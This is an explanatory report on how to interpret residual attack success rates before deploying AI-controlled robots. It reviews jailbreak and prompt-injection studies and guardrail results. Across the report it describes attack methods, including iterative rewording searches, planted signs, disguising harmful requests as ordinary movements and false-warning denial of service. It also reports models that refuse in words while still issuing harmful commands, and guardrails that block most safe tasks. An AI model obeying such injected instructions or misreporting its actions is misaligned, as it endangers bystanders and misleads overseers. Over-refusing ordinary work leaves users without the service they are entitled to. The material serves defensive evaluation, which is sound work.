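# What Residual Attack Success Rate Is Acceptable Before Deploying Physical Agents

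## What is a residual attack success rate, and why does it matter for robots?

A physical agent is a robot, vehicle, drone or other machine in which an AI model chooses at least some of the actions. People can sometimes trick the model into unsafe behavior by wording a request cleverly or by leaving text where the machine's camera will capture it. Developers add defenses that stop many of these attacks, but not all. The residual attack success rate is the fraction of attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal with every defense switched on.

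Whoever deploys the machine has to decide whether its residual attack success rate is low enough. That depends largely on the machine's components and on what lies between the AI model and the motors. A rate of 3% may be tolerable in a chatbot, where a successful attack usually produces text the developer doesn't want. The same rate sounds alarming in a forklift but hardly matters in a small robot vacuum cleaner.

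### How an AI-controlled robot works

Google DeepMind asked Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, to place a watering can in a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A vision-language-action model produces these movements by turning camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into motor commands. For jobs with many steps, a second model acts as a planner. It talks with the user, works out the steps, passes them to the first model and tracks whether they succeed. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists text, images, video and audio as the planner's inputs. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a newer vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026.

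*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that modern models of this type share. A visual encoder turns each camera image into numbers. A language backbone, which is a large language model, combines those numbers with the instruction and, in many systems, with readings from the robot's joints. An action decoder then converts the result into motor commands, sometimes several at once, so that the robot moves briefly before it plans again. Because the backbone is a language model, the robot inherits the weaknesses of language models.

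Other robots have only the planner. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a language model breaks a request, such as cleaning the kitchen, into a sequence of actions. A translation module turns each action into program calls or simple motor commands that the hardware can execute, and the sensors report the outcome back to the planner. This design helps defenders because the planner produces an explicit plan that software can inspect before anything moves. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single model that turns camera input into motor commands may produce no such plan.

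Below the AI, a low-level controller made of conventional software keeps the robot balanced, limits its force and steers its limbs clear of obstacles. Safety hardware, such as an emergency stop button or a scanner that halts the robot when someone steps too close, is separate from both. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for a smaller vision-language-action model, recommends low-level controllers and hardware safety mechanisms as separate layers, alongside a reasoning model that judges whether an action makes sense.

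The hardware is separate because the AI model's own caution is not guaranteed. Google DeepMind designed its earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 models to stop work when a person enters their operating area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that planning cannot guarantee safe execution. It recommends checking physical limits, distance from people and authorization while the robot is running, and keeping an independent emergency stop.

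### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and guardrails

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in what the model reads, sees or hears. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) gives the examples of a printed notice on a counter, a label on an appliance and a sign on a wall, none of which changes the user's own instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs this way to attack AI systems for driving, aerial object tracking and emergency drone landing, as well as a real robotic vehicle.

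In this kind of attack, the camera works and the model reads the text correctly, but it mistakenly treats the text as an order. Liu and colleagues call this a problem of authority. They doubt that a filter for malicious text can solve it, since the planted sentence may be harmless in itself, such as "Turn left here." A driverless car also can't ignore all writing, because it has to obey road signs.

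Attackers can also deceive a robot's sensors, tamper with its training data, or alter commands on the network between the robot and a model in the cloud. Robots that can do more have more of these routes. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) contrasts a face-recognition door control, which an attacker can reach only through what its sensors pick up, with a robot that has memory and software tools, each of which gives an attacker another way in.

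A guardrail is software outside the main model that checks inputs, plans or actions and can block them. Huang and colleagues review one that checks each plan against safety rules in formal logic, given what the robot currently knows about its surroundings, and repairs plans that break them. It cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%. A decision to deploy has to rest on figures like the second, the rate that remains with the guardrail running.

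### What the percentage counts

Suppose testers put up 100 signs, one at a time, along a delivery robot's route, each instructing it to leave the pavement. If the robot obeys 3 of them with all its defenses running, its residual attack success rate is 3%.

The rate in this example depends on how successes are counted. The 3% is an attempt-level rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. Suppose the testers worked at 20 street corners, with five differently worded signs at each. The scenario-level rate is the share of test scenarios, here corners, in which at least one attempt succeeds. For the same robot, that rate would be 15% (3 in 20) if the three successes came at three different corners, and 5% (1 in 20) if they all came at one.

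We also need to define "obeys". Perhaps the robot planned to leave the pavement ten times, but its low-level controller blocked the movement seven times. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the two stages separately. Their planning-layer rate is the share of test tasks in which the plan meets the attacker's goal, and their execution-layer rate is the share in which the final physical state does. In this example, the planning-layer rate is 10% and the execution-layer rate is 3%. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.3, a rough measure of how often a corrupted plan turns into a corrupted action.

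Many tests of language models count an attack as successful as soon as the model fails to refuse. For a robot, this overstates the danger, because the robot may lack the skill, be unable to reach the object, or be stopped by its own collision limits. Such tests can also understate the danger. Huang and colleagues describe cases in which a model declined a harmful request in words but still generated the commands to carry it out.

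A robot can also have a low rate because it refuses too much. One that refuses every instruction has a residual rate of zero but is useless, so the rate means little without the share of ordinary tasks that the robot still completes. The testers in the example also fixed their 100 signs in advance. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and changes the attack to defeat it, would study the three signs that worked and base the next hundred on them.

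### How a robot differs from a chatbot

When a chatbot produces something harmful, a person usually still has to act on the text before anyone is injured. A robot's output is movement, which can injure someone directly. Li and colleagues observe in their survey of vision-language-action models that no content filter can correct a physical accident after it happens. A filter that works beforehand has to be fast, because a correct decision may be useless if it arrives milliseconds late. Small errors also compound, because one wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, and the following movement starts from there.

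Whether a command is dangerous depends on where the robot is. Huang and colleagues give the example of moving forward, which is harmless in an open space but catastrophic at a cliff edge or close to a person. A chatbot developer can list things the model should never write, but listing movements a robot should never make is much harder because nearly all of them are safe in some settings.

An attack on a robot can also endanger bystanders. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is often the only person who reads the result, but a delivery robot may pass pedestrians who have accepted no terms of service and may not know that an AI model is steering it. The attacker doesn't need an account, because anyone within sight or earshot can give input to a robot that reads signs and listens to voices.

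A chatbot in doubt can refuse, which usually causes only some annoyance. The nearest equivalent for a robot is to stop, but for some robots stopping is itself dangerous. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) contrasts fixed industrial arms with walking humanoids. A fixed arm comes to a harmless standstill when a safety device cuts its power, and manufacturers can already get that function certified. A walking humanoid would fall over if its power were cut, so it has to keep its balance until it comes to a standstill. That depends on working control software, and no certified method of doing it exists yet.

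*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) tries to keep the robot in states from which a fallback controller can reliably bring it to rest. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) tested a learned stop in simulation from 179,650 starting states unlike those in its training. The stop succeeded 96.4% of the time, which leaves about 6,500 failures even with no attack on the robot. A guardrail that stops a humanoid whenever there is doubt therefore creates some danger itself, and an attacker's only aim may be to trigger a stop at the wrong moment.

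### Failures per hour and successes per attack

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, a situation that could injure someone, from harm, the injury itself. A delivery robot standing in the road because of a sign is a hazard. If a cyclist rides into it and breaks an arm, the broken arm is the harm. The test with 100 signs measures how often the attacker can create the hazard, but not how often someone gets hurt as a result.

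Engineers have also traditionally separated accidents from attacks. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division, in which safety deals with random faults and unintended interactions, and security deals with deliberate adversaries. In a robot, accidents and attacks often have the same result. A laser sensor can register an obstacle that is not there because someone aimed a laser at it or because of an unlucky reflection, and the robot may brake hard either way. The cause makes no difference to a person walking behind the robot, but it matters a great deal when estimating the risk, because engineers measure safety and security in different units.

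Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making protective functions reliable enough for the risk they guard against. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour for a function in continuous use, whereas AI security researchers report successes per attack. Converting between the two requires an estimate of the number of attacks per hour of operation. At a 3% success rate, the delivery robot would obey no signs in a locked warehouse where nobody puts any up, but an average of 1.5 a day on a street where passers-by try fifty a day.

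Even the second figure is only a count of signs obeyed, so estimating injuries requires a further assumption about how often a robot in the road leads to one. The test provides neither that rate nor the number of signs, which is especially hard to estimate. An engineer can predict how fast a brake will wear from records of similar brakes, but the number of signs depends on what people decide to do, and they may decide differently once they hear that three of the wordings work.

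## How often do attacks on AI-controlled robots succeed, with and without defenses?

Without a guardrail, most published attacks on AI-controlled robots succeed more than half the time, and some succeed every time. Guardrails designed for robots have cut the success rate to between 0% and about 10% in their developers' own tests. But against one attack published in 2026, none of four other defenses brought the rate below 75%. The researchers counted different events as a success, so a lower percentage doesn't always mean a safer robot.

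### What counts as a success

Researchers define a successful attack in different ways, and the success rate usually falls with each stricter definition. Suppose someone orders a warehouse robot to knock a shelf onto a worker. Some researchers count a success as soon as the model fails to refuse. Others require it to write a plan for knocking over the shelf, or also check that the robot could carry out the plan. Many plans fail that check, for example because they call a function the robot doesn't have or ask it to pick something up while its only gripper is full. Stricter tests count only cases in which the robot moves. There may still be no worker near the shelf, so an even stricter definition would require a person to be in danger.

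Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured two of these stages separately in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*. Their attack, Blindfold, turns a harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking movements. They counted how many attacks got past the model's refusals and an added safety check, then how many of those achieved the intended physical result in a household simulator.

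| Model planning the robot's actions | Attacks that got past the defenses | Share of those that achieved the result | Share of all attacks that achieved the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 77.6% | about 72% |
| Phi-4-14B | 98.1% | 46.9% | about 46% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Phi-4-14B, a small Microsoft model, is slightly more vulnerable than GPT-4o by the first measure, but GPT-4o is much more vulnerable by the last because it writes commands that work. A buyer who compared the 98.1% for one robot with the 72% for another would choose the wrong robot.

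*BadRobot* (Zhang et al., 2025) exploited the mismatch mentioned earlier, in which a model refuses in words but still issues the commands. A test that checks only for refusals would miss these successful attacks.

None of the experiments described here deliberately put a person in danger. Huang, Yang and colleagues used a toy in place of a human victim and told the model that it was a person. The success rates therefore measure, at most, whether the robot carried out the attacker's intended movement, and many measure only the model's text output.

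### Jailbreaks by the robot's user

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, the best-known attack. One language model writes a request to the robot, a second scores the robot's response, and the first revises the request, for up to ten rounds. Another model checks whether the robot could run the commands in its response.

The team chose seven harmful tasks for each of three systems and ran each task five times. The systems were Dolphins, a driving model from Nvidia; a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot with GPT-4o as its planner; and the Unitree Go2, a robot dog on sale to the public. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials on each system. Simply asking for the same actions worked in 5 of 35 trials on Dolphins, 1 on the Jackal and 3 on the Go2.

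The three scores of 100% measure different events. Dolphins only had to write a plan that would be dangerous if a car followed it, whereas the robot dog had to perform the action. Each trial also allowed up to ten rewordings, so a score of 100% means that in every trial the search found a wording that worked, not that every wording worked. This makes it closer to a scenario-level rate than an attempt-level rate.

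PAIR, the chatbot attack from which RoboPAIR was developed, succeeded in only 5 of 35 trials (14%) on the Jackal. Its requests often led to commands that misused the robot's functions. Someone who tested the Jackal only with PAIR might have wrongly concluded that the robot was fairly resistant. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of resistance if the attack is poorly suited to robots.

BadRobot relied on wording rather than automated search. It exploited the mismatch between words and commands, and also used role-play and harmless-sounding descriptions of harmful acts. Other researchers have since reused its collection of malicious instructions, which covers physical harm, privacy violations, sabotage and fraud. When Huang, Yang and colleagues tried each attack once against robots with a safety check, BadRobot's methods got past the check less than 55% of the time on open-weight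 models and less than 40% on closed ones.

Under the same conditions, Blindfold got past the defenses more than 80% of the time on all eight models. The researchers used 187 harmful instructions and repeated each experiment ten times. They report that 60.3% to 74.5% of bypasses then achieved the physical result, but both of their figures in the table above fall outside that range.

They also tried 20 harmful instructions on a real robot arm with GPT-4o as its planner. Eighteen got past the defenses and the arm carried out 12, even with its built-in limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles switched on. The team had supplied the positions of the objects. A robot that had to find them with its cameras would probably fail more often, at both harmful and useful tasks.

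That kind of clumsiness protects people for now, but the protection may not last. Huang, Yang and colleagues found that larger and closed models were generally more likely to complete the task after a bypass. If the refusal rate stays the same while the robot gets better at its job, more attacks will end in the movement the attacker intended.

### Attacks through signs, speech and sensors

Burbano and colleagues searched for prompt-injection signs that would work across many views of a scene, then tested them on images not used in the search. They counted an attack as successful when the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. They also recorded how often it gave that answer with no sign present.

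| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Tracking a car from the air | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

InternVL, an open-weight model, gave the attacker's answer on a third of the driving images without any attack. Adding the sign raised that rate by about 18 percentage points, to 51%, so the 51% is partly due to the model's poor driving. A residual attack success rate should always be reported with this baseline. Otherwise a developer could spend months on a guardrail against signs when the model needs better training.

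The researchers then placed printed signs in front of a small robotic car while another vehicle blocked its path. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 88% when the sign was on the other vehicle and 93% when it stood to the side, compared with 4% with no sign. The researchers scored the attack on photographs from the car's camera, so these figures appear to count commands to move forward rather than collisions. GPT-4o's output sometimes included a warning that moving forward could cause a crash, followed by a command to proceed.

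Burbano and colleagues followed the attack through to the landing in a flight simulator, where a sign diverted the drone to a hazardous roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the safe roof. The success rate stayed high through to the landing because nothing could overrule the model's answer before the drone acted on it. They tested no defense, so these rates apply to unprotected systems.

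In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) ran more trials on a simpler task. A simulated wheeled robot read a label and drove to one of two zones, and an attack succeeded if the robot drove to the wrong one. Dorzhiev tested three malicious wordings on five language models, with 100 runs of each combination. Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Gemma-3n-E4B sent the robot to the wrong zone in every run. Llama-3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B always ignored one wording and always followed the other two.

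In 14 of the 15 combinations, the rate was exactly 0% or 100%. Dorzhiev set the models to choose the most likely next word each time, so repeating the same label mostly produced the same answer. A hundred runs therefore give a good estimate for one sentence but very little evidence about the next one an attacker might write. Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs, partly because some earlier studies used only five, but a developer would usually learn more from testing 100 different wordings than from repeating one wording 100 times.

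In the same study, a robot running DeepSeek-V4-Flash received false laser-scanner readings, and the model acted on them in all 30 runs of each variant. This attack requires access to the robot's internal network, which, as Dorzhiev points out, an attacker could also use to command the motors directly. But false readings are harder to notice than direct commands because the robot's logs show a sensible reaction to an obstacle.

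### What guardrails leave over

Guardrails for robots intervene at different points. *RoboGuard*-style systems inspect a finished plan. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes SELP, which applies logical rules while the model is still writing the plan, and VLSA, which adjusts individual movements to prevent collisions. A filter like VLSA can stop an arm from hitting a table, but it doesn't revise the plan that led to the movement.

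*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboGuard, the guardrail mentioned in the previous section. RoboGuard starts with three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A language model turns these into specific rules for the robot's current map, such as not driving to where a person is standing. Conventional software then checks the robot's plan against the specific rules. The model that writes them doesn't receive the user's request, so an attacker can't use the request to influence the rules.

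The team tested seven harmful tasks, each worded ten ways, in three types of simulated surroundings, for a total of 210 trials per attack. RoboPAIR requests prepared in advance succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it, or about 5 trials in 210. On a real Jackal robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests. The researchers attribute this better result to the simulated scenes being harder.

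RoboPAIR attacks run directly against the guarded robot succeeded 2.5% of the time when the attacker could see only the guardrail's inputs and outputs, and 5.2% of the time when it could also see the robot's map and the guardrail's internal rules. The paper's headline figure of "below 3%" leaves out the 5.2% result, which is more relevant for a robot that thousands of people can buy and take apart.

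The remaining failures came from missing or wrong rules. Some trials, for instance, required the guardrail to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped the rule-writing model from reasoning step by step, the rate in one environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random. A residual rate applies only to the exact configuration tested, so a developer who swaps the model inside the guardrail for a cheaper one has to measure the rate again.

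*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that checks each action against the current scene and the robot's recent actions. A vision-language model writes the checks as short pieces of code, such as one that would block the robot from turning on a microwave with a fork inside. In a household simulator, three types of GPT-4o agent under a role-play jailbreak carried out an average of 87% of hazardous tasks without a guardrail and 5.22% with RoboSafe. The jailbreak was fixed in advance and was not adapted to the guardrail.

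The 5.22% also applies only to hazards that a single action can cause. RoboSafe did much worse on tasks that become dangerous over several steps, such as turning on a stove and leaving it on. Even with nobody attacking the robot, the agents produced safe plans for only 37% of these tasks, up from 10%.

Dorzhiev's text firewall searches the words a robot has read or heard for suspicious patterns and sends doubtful cases to a second language model. It stopped every attack with a known pattern, but let through 58 of 570 disguised attacks (10.2%). There were 19 disguised versions, each tried 30 times.

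Two of the 19 disguises account for the entire 10.2% average. One got through in all 30 trials and the other in 28. An attacker who tries each disguise once will therefore probably find one that works, and can then reuse it with almost certain success. The 10.2% would be a fair forecast only if attackers kept choosing among the 19 at random. The initial pattern search classed both successful disguises as harmless, so they never reached the second model.

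A guardrail that looks only for danger will miss some attacks. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that reads a false notice and takes medicine to the wrong nursing station, driving safely and hitting nobody. The paper's defense requires a person to approve and digitally sign the mission, including the permitted objects, places and actions. Software then rejects any action outside the mission, regardless of the AI model's output.

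In 240 trials with injected instructions, the models proposed an action outside the mission 109 times, and the AuthGuard-R gate blocked all 109. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed such actions in 18% of trials with fixed wordings and 20% with adaptive ones, compared with 83% and 60% for Qwen2.5 7B. The adaptive attacker learned from the planning model's replies but received no detailed feedback from the gate, so the experiment doesn't show how well the gate withstands someone trying to defeat it. The experiment also didn't use a robot or simulator.

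The gate failed once during development. It approved an unwanted return to base because the researchers had forgotten to specify that the robot should return only when its battery was low. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. With this kind of defense, much of the residual risk comes from mistakes by the people who write the missions rather than from the AI model.

| Defense | Success without it | Success with it | Safe commands still completed | Cost in time or computing | Adaptive attacker? |
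|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% fixed; 2.5% to 5.2% adaptive | All ten types tested | One extra model query | Yes, with up to full view of its internal state |
| RoboSafe | 87% | 5.22% | 89.0%, down from 96.2% | 0.15 seconds per action, up from 0.13 | No |
| RIPA firewall | 0% to 100%, by model and wording | 0% known patterns; 10.2% disguised | All 20 tested | Extra model query for doubtful text | Partly: disguises written to evade its rules, then fixed |
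| AuthGuard-R | 109 of 240 | 0 of those 109 | All seven tested | Estimated by formula | Partly: adapted to the planning model only |

The defenses in this table can't reliably be ranked against each other, because none of these studies tested all four on the same robot against the same attack. RoboGuard's attacker wanted the robot to do harm, while AuthGuard-R's wanted it to do something unauthorized but harmless. RoboSafe's figure counts tasks completed in a simulator, and the firewall's counts text that got through a filter.

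Results for the Blindfold attack show how much the choice of attack matters. Huang, Yang and colleagues tested it against three other defenses, with GPT-4o as the planner. It got past Llama Guard, which filters a model's inputs and outputs, in 86.1% of attempts; SafeDecoding, which steers the model's choice of words, in 88.7%; and VeriSafe, which checks the output against formal rules, in 76.5%. Fewer attacks would have ended in a completed task. That comparison did not include RoboGuard, which might do better because it considers where people and objects are. Its 2.3% rate is not evidence of that, because it was measured against RoboPAIR, which makes no comparable effort to disguise harmful movements as ordinary ones.

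### What the defenses cost

*RoboSafe* shows how a guardrail can refuse too much by comparing its own method with ThinkSafe, an earlier guardrail that asks a model whether each action is harmful. Under the role-play jailbreak, agents using ThinkSafe still carried out an average of about 7% of hazardous tasks, close to the 5% with RoboSafe. But ThinkSafe also cut the completion rate on ordinary, safe tasks to 24%, from 96% with no guardrail. An owner who could switch off a guardrail that made a household robot fail at three quarters of its chores would probably do so, and attacks would then succeed as often as they do with no defense.

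AgentSpec, which relies on rules written by people, had the opposite problem. Agents using it still completed 91% of safe tasks, but they also carried out about 67% of hazardous ones under the jailbreak. RoboSafe's loss of about seven percentage points on safe tasks looks modest beside either of these problems, but a robot given 100 safe tasks a day would still fail at about seven more of them than it would without RoboSafe.

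There is little evidence on how often the other defenses refuse safe commands. AuthGuard-R accepted all seven safe actions in its test, but a guardrail that wrongly refused one safe command in ten would have a nearly even chance of doing the same.

Defenses can also slow a robot down. The reported increase for RoboSafe, from 0.13 to 0.15 seconds per action, is surprisingly small for a system that consults a second AI model, and a developer should measure it again on the actual robot and network. For RoboGuard, Ravichandran and colleagues instead report one model query and about 4,300 tokens, the units of text a model processes. The attacker needed more, at 15 queries and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens, but an engineer can't use these counts to determine whether the check finishes before a moving robot reaches a person. Average delay wouldn't be enough either, because rare long pauses can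 harm control even when the average is small, as Chepuri and Srivastava note.

Some attackers want the robot to refuse its task. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied false but plausible warnings that keep a robot stopped or distracted. Defenses changed the form of the disruption without ending it. A robot can't safely ignore warnings, because some of them are real. If it stops for every shout of "fire", anyone can halt it, and if it pauses to verify each one, the attacker still succeeds in delaying it.

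Most of the tests above would count such a stop as a success for the defense, or not record it at all. That is reasonable for a small delivery robot on an empty pavement, but much less so for one carrying urgent medicine or for a walking humanoid that may fall when it stops. AuthGuard-R also blocks ordinary actions when its checks fail, so an attacker who can disrupt those checks can stop the mission without getting a bad command approved. Chepuri and Srivastava propose a small set of emergency actions that the robot may always take, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position.

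### Ad hoc tests and a shared benchmark

In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for testing attacks and defenses on small, ad hoc datasets. They add that studies of defenses focus on blocking attacks and neglect whether the robot can still follow safe commands.

The first complaint applies to most of this work. RoboGuard's seven harmful tasks came from the RoboPAIR study, and the same five researchers wrote both papers. RoboSafe used eight examples from the training portion of the benchmark on which it was then tested. Huang, Yang and colleagues removed tasks that their simulator couldn't perform. Each choice is understandable, but a defense may do well on familiar tasks and badly on those in a customer's building. The second complaint applies to the comparison of defenses against Blindfold, which gives only attack success rates, but not to RoboSafe, which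 reports its losses on safe tasks in detail.

RoboJailBench pairs every harmful goal with a safe one in the same scene. In one image, the harmful goal is to smash a water bottle on a counter and the safe goal is to put it in a drawer. A guardrail that blocks every request involving the bottle therefore scores better at stopping harmful goals but worse at allowing safe ones. The researchers drew up 18 categories of harm, including collisions, excessive force, trespassing and secret recording, from robot safety standards, accident reports and other sources. They created 90 images that cover these categories evenly and added goals to 100 images from each of five existing datasets.

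Shared data would let researchers compare defenses at the same stage and on the same tasks. However, the benchmark uses still images and scores the model's output, so it can't show whether a robot would complete the movement. Its summary measure, the security rate, also averages over all the attacks. A defense that stopped three attacks completely and never stopped a fourth would have a security rate of 75%, but an attacker who knew this would use the fourth every time.

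## How much does the rate rise when the attacker adapts?

In tests of AI software agents, attackers who adapted to a defense have raised the attack success rate from about 1% to more than 95%. In another test, a better-trained attacker raised it from 3% to 91% against the same model. These agents write code, handle messages and operate computers, but none of them controls a robot. The percentages therefore don't apply directly to physical agents, though most of the reasons for the rise do.

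A fixed set of known attacks understates the risk because the developer can prepare for it. If the developer of the delivery robot trains it to ignore the three signs that worked in the 100-sign test and then repeats the test, the rate falls to 0%, even if a slightly reworded sign would work as well as the old ones did. The test understates the risk even when the developer never looks at the test set, because researchers usually collected the attacks from successes against older models. An attacker can wait for the finished product and look for attacks that still work.

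### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

The researchers used four kinds of attack, each of which scores the result of one attempt and uses the score to improve the next. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes in wording would help. In reinforcement learning attacks, a language model proposes wordings and learns from the ones that score well. Search attacks keep the best wordings and have a language model produce variations on them. The fourth kind used human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest. For each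 defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

One of the 12 defenses, Spotlighting, uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which to follow. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and messaging. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, and the team's search attack more than 95%. The contestants found 265 attacks that worked.

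The results were similar for Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a prerequisite for the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the agent treats the malicious task as part of that request.

Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without these prompt-based defenses. The defenses blocked particular wordings but did not fix the underlying weakness. A robot's developer could easily make the same mistake by adding the text of each newly discovered sign to a list of forbidden phrases.

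However, the 95% doesn't predict how many real attacks would succeed, because the researchers tested whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break, and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also tested different defenses on different tasks, so their results can't show which of the 12 is best.

### One model, two attackers

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much the rate depends on the attacker. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested Fable and several of its other models with Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade plants instructions in material that a coding agent reads. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all.

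Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions on the same 40 scenarios, with and without its prompt injection probes, which are guardrails that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it. The table gives results for models using thinking, Anthropic's term for reasoning step by step before answering.

| Model | Probes | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
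|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

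For Opus 5, a stronger attacker raised the attempt-level success rate from 2.68% to 90.93% without probes and from 0.39% to 18.21% with them. The rates with probes matter more for deployment because they are closer to a residual rate. A buyer who saw only the 0.39% would have expected about one success in 256 attempts, but the stronger attacker succeeded in nearly one in five.

The stronger attacker also changed how the models ranked. With probes on, Fable 5.1 had the highest rate of the three models against the earlier attacker and the lowest against the stronger one. So a developer can't rely on a test with a weak attacker even to choose between two models.

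Gray Swan had trained both versions of Shade on these scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran them unchanged on the newer ones. An attacker who trained directly on Opus 5 might succeed more often. This suggests that someone without access to the latest version of a robot could practice on an older one.

In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate filter sends requests it flags as possible hacking to Opus 4.8, and it did this for about 64% of requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter was meant to prevent hacking misuse, but it made the system more vulnerable to the attacks in this test.

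These figures imply that the stronger attacker succeeded in nearly nine in ten requests that Opus 4.8 handled. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, which uses attacks collected in advance, the same older model failed once in the 1,653 runs that Fable 5.1's filter passed to it. The tasks were not identical, but a gap this large suggests that the fixed benchmark was a poor predictor of how the model would perform against a trained attacker.

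Model settings can also affect the rate. Against the stronger attacker, Sonnet 5's rate was 19.47% with thinking and 40.30% without it. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier results labeled "without thinking" came from runs with thinking on, because a default setting had changed.

### Attempts and scenarios

In 8,000 attempts by the earlier attacker across 40 scenarios, Opus 5 resisted more than 97% of the attempts, but at least one attempt worked in 27 of the scenarios (68%). The attempt-level rate is more useful if each attacker gets only one try, like a passer-by shouting an order at a robot. If the attacker can keep trying until something works, the scenario-level rate is more useful.

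The probes show why a developer needs to know both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one does. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 by four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. If the successes were evenly spread, the attacker would need five or six tries on average instead of about one. The extra tries would be an obstacle to someone who has to hang each sign in a busy street, but not to someone who can test the signs in private.

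When very few attacks succeed, the per-attempt and per-scenario success rates can rank models differently. In tests where the agents operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5. The successes against Fable 5.1 came in two of the 14 scenarios, while those against Opus 5 all came in one. Fable 5.1 therefore looks better by attempts and worse by scenarios, although Anthropic notes that the difference in attempts is too small to distinguish from chance.

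Neither rate measures how bad the outcome is. A developer who finds one vulnerable scenario out of 14 has to look at what happens in it, because a delivery robot taking a longer route is much less serious than one driving onto a railway crossing.

### Scores that go out of date

A published rate can become outdated without any change to the model. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In Anthropic's September card, the figure for the same model was 4.8%.

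Gray Swan builds this benchmark from attacks that people submit to its public contests, and keeps those that work across many models. Between the two cards, the reported set gained 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Anthropic also began testing with the filters that pass some requests to older models, which may have contributed to the rise. The new attacks and scenarios are the more likely explanation, because those older models made no noticeable difference to the Fable models' scores on this benchmark.

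The benchmark comparison also leaves out the models that people attacked in the contests. Anthropic says these models typically score worse because participants tailor attacks to them. Excluding them makes the comparison fairer, but a robot's developer should expect the higher success rate of tailored attacks if people are likely to single out that robot.

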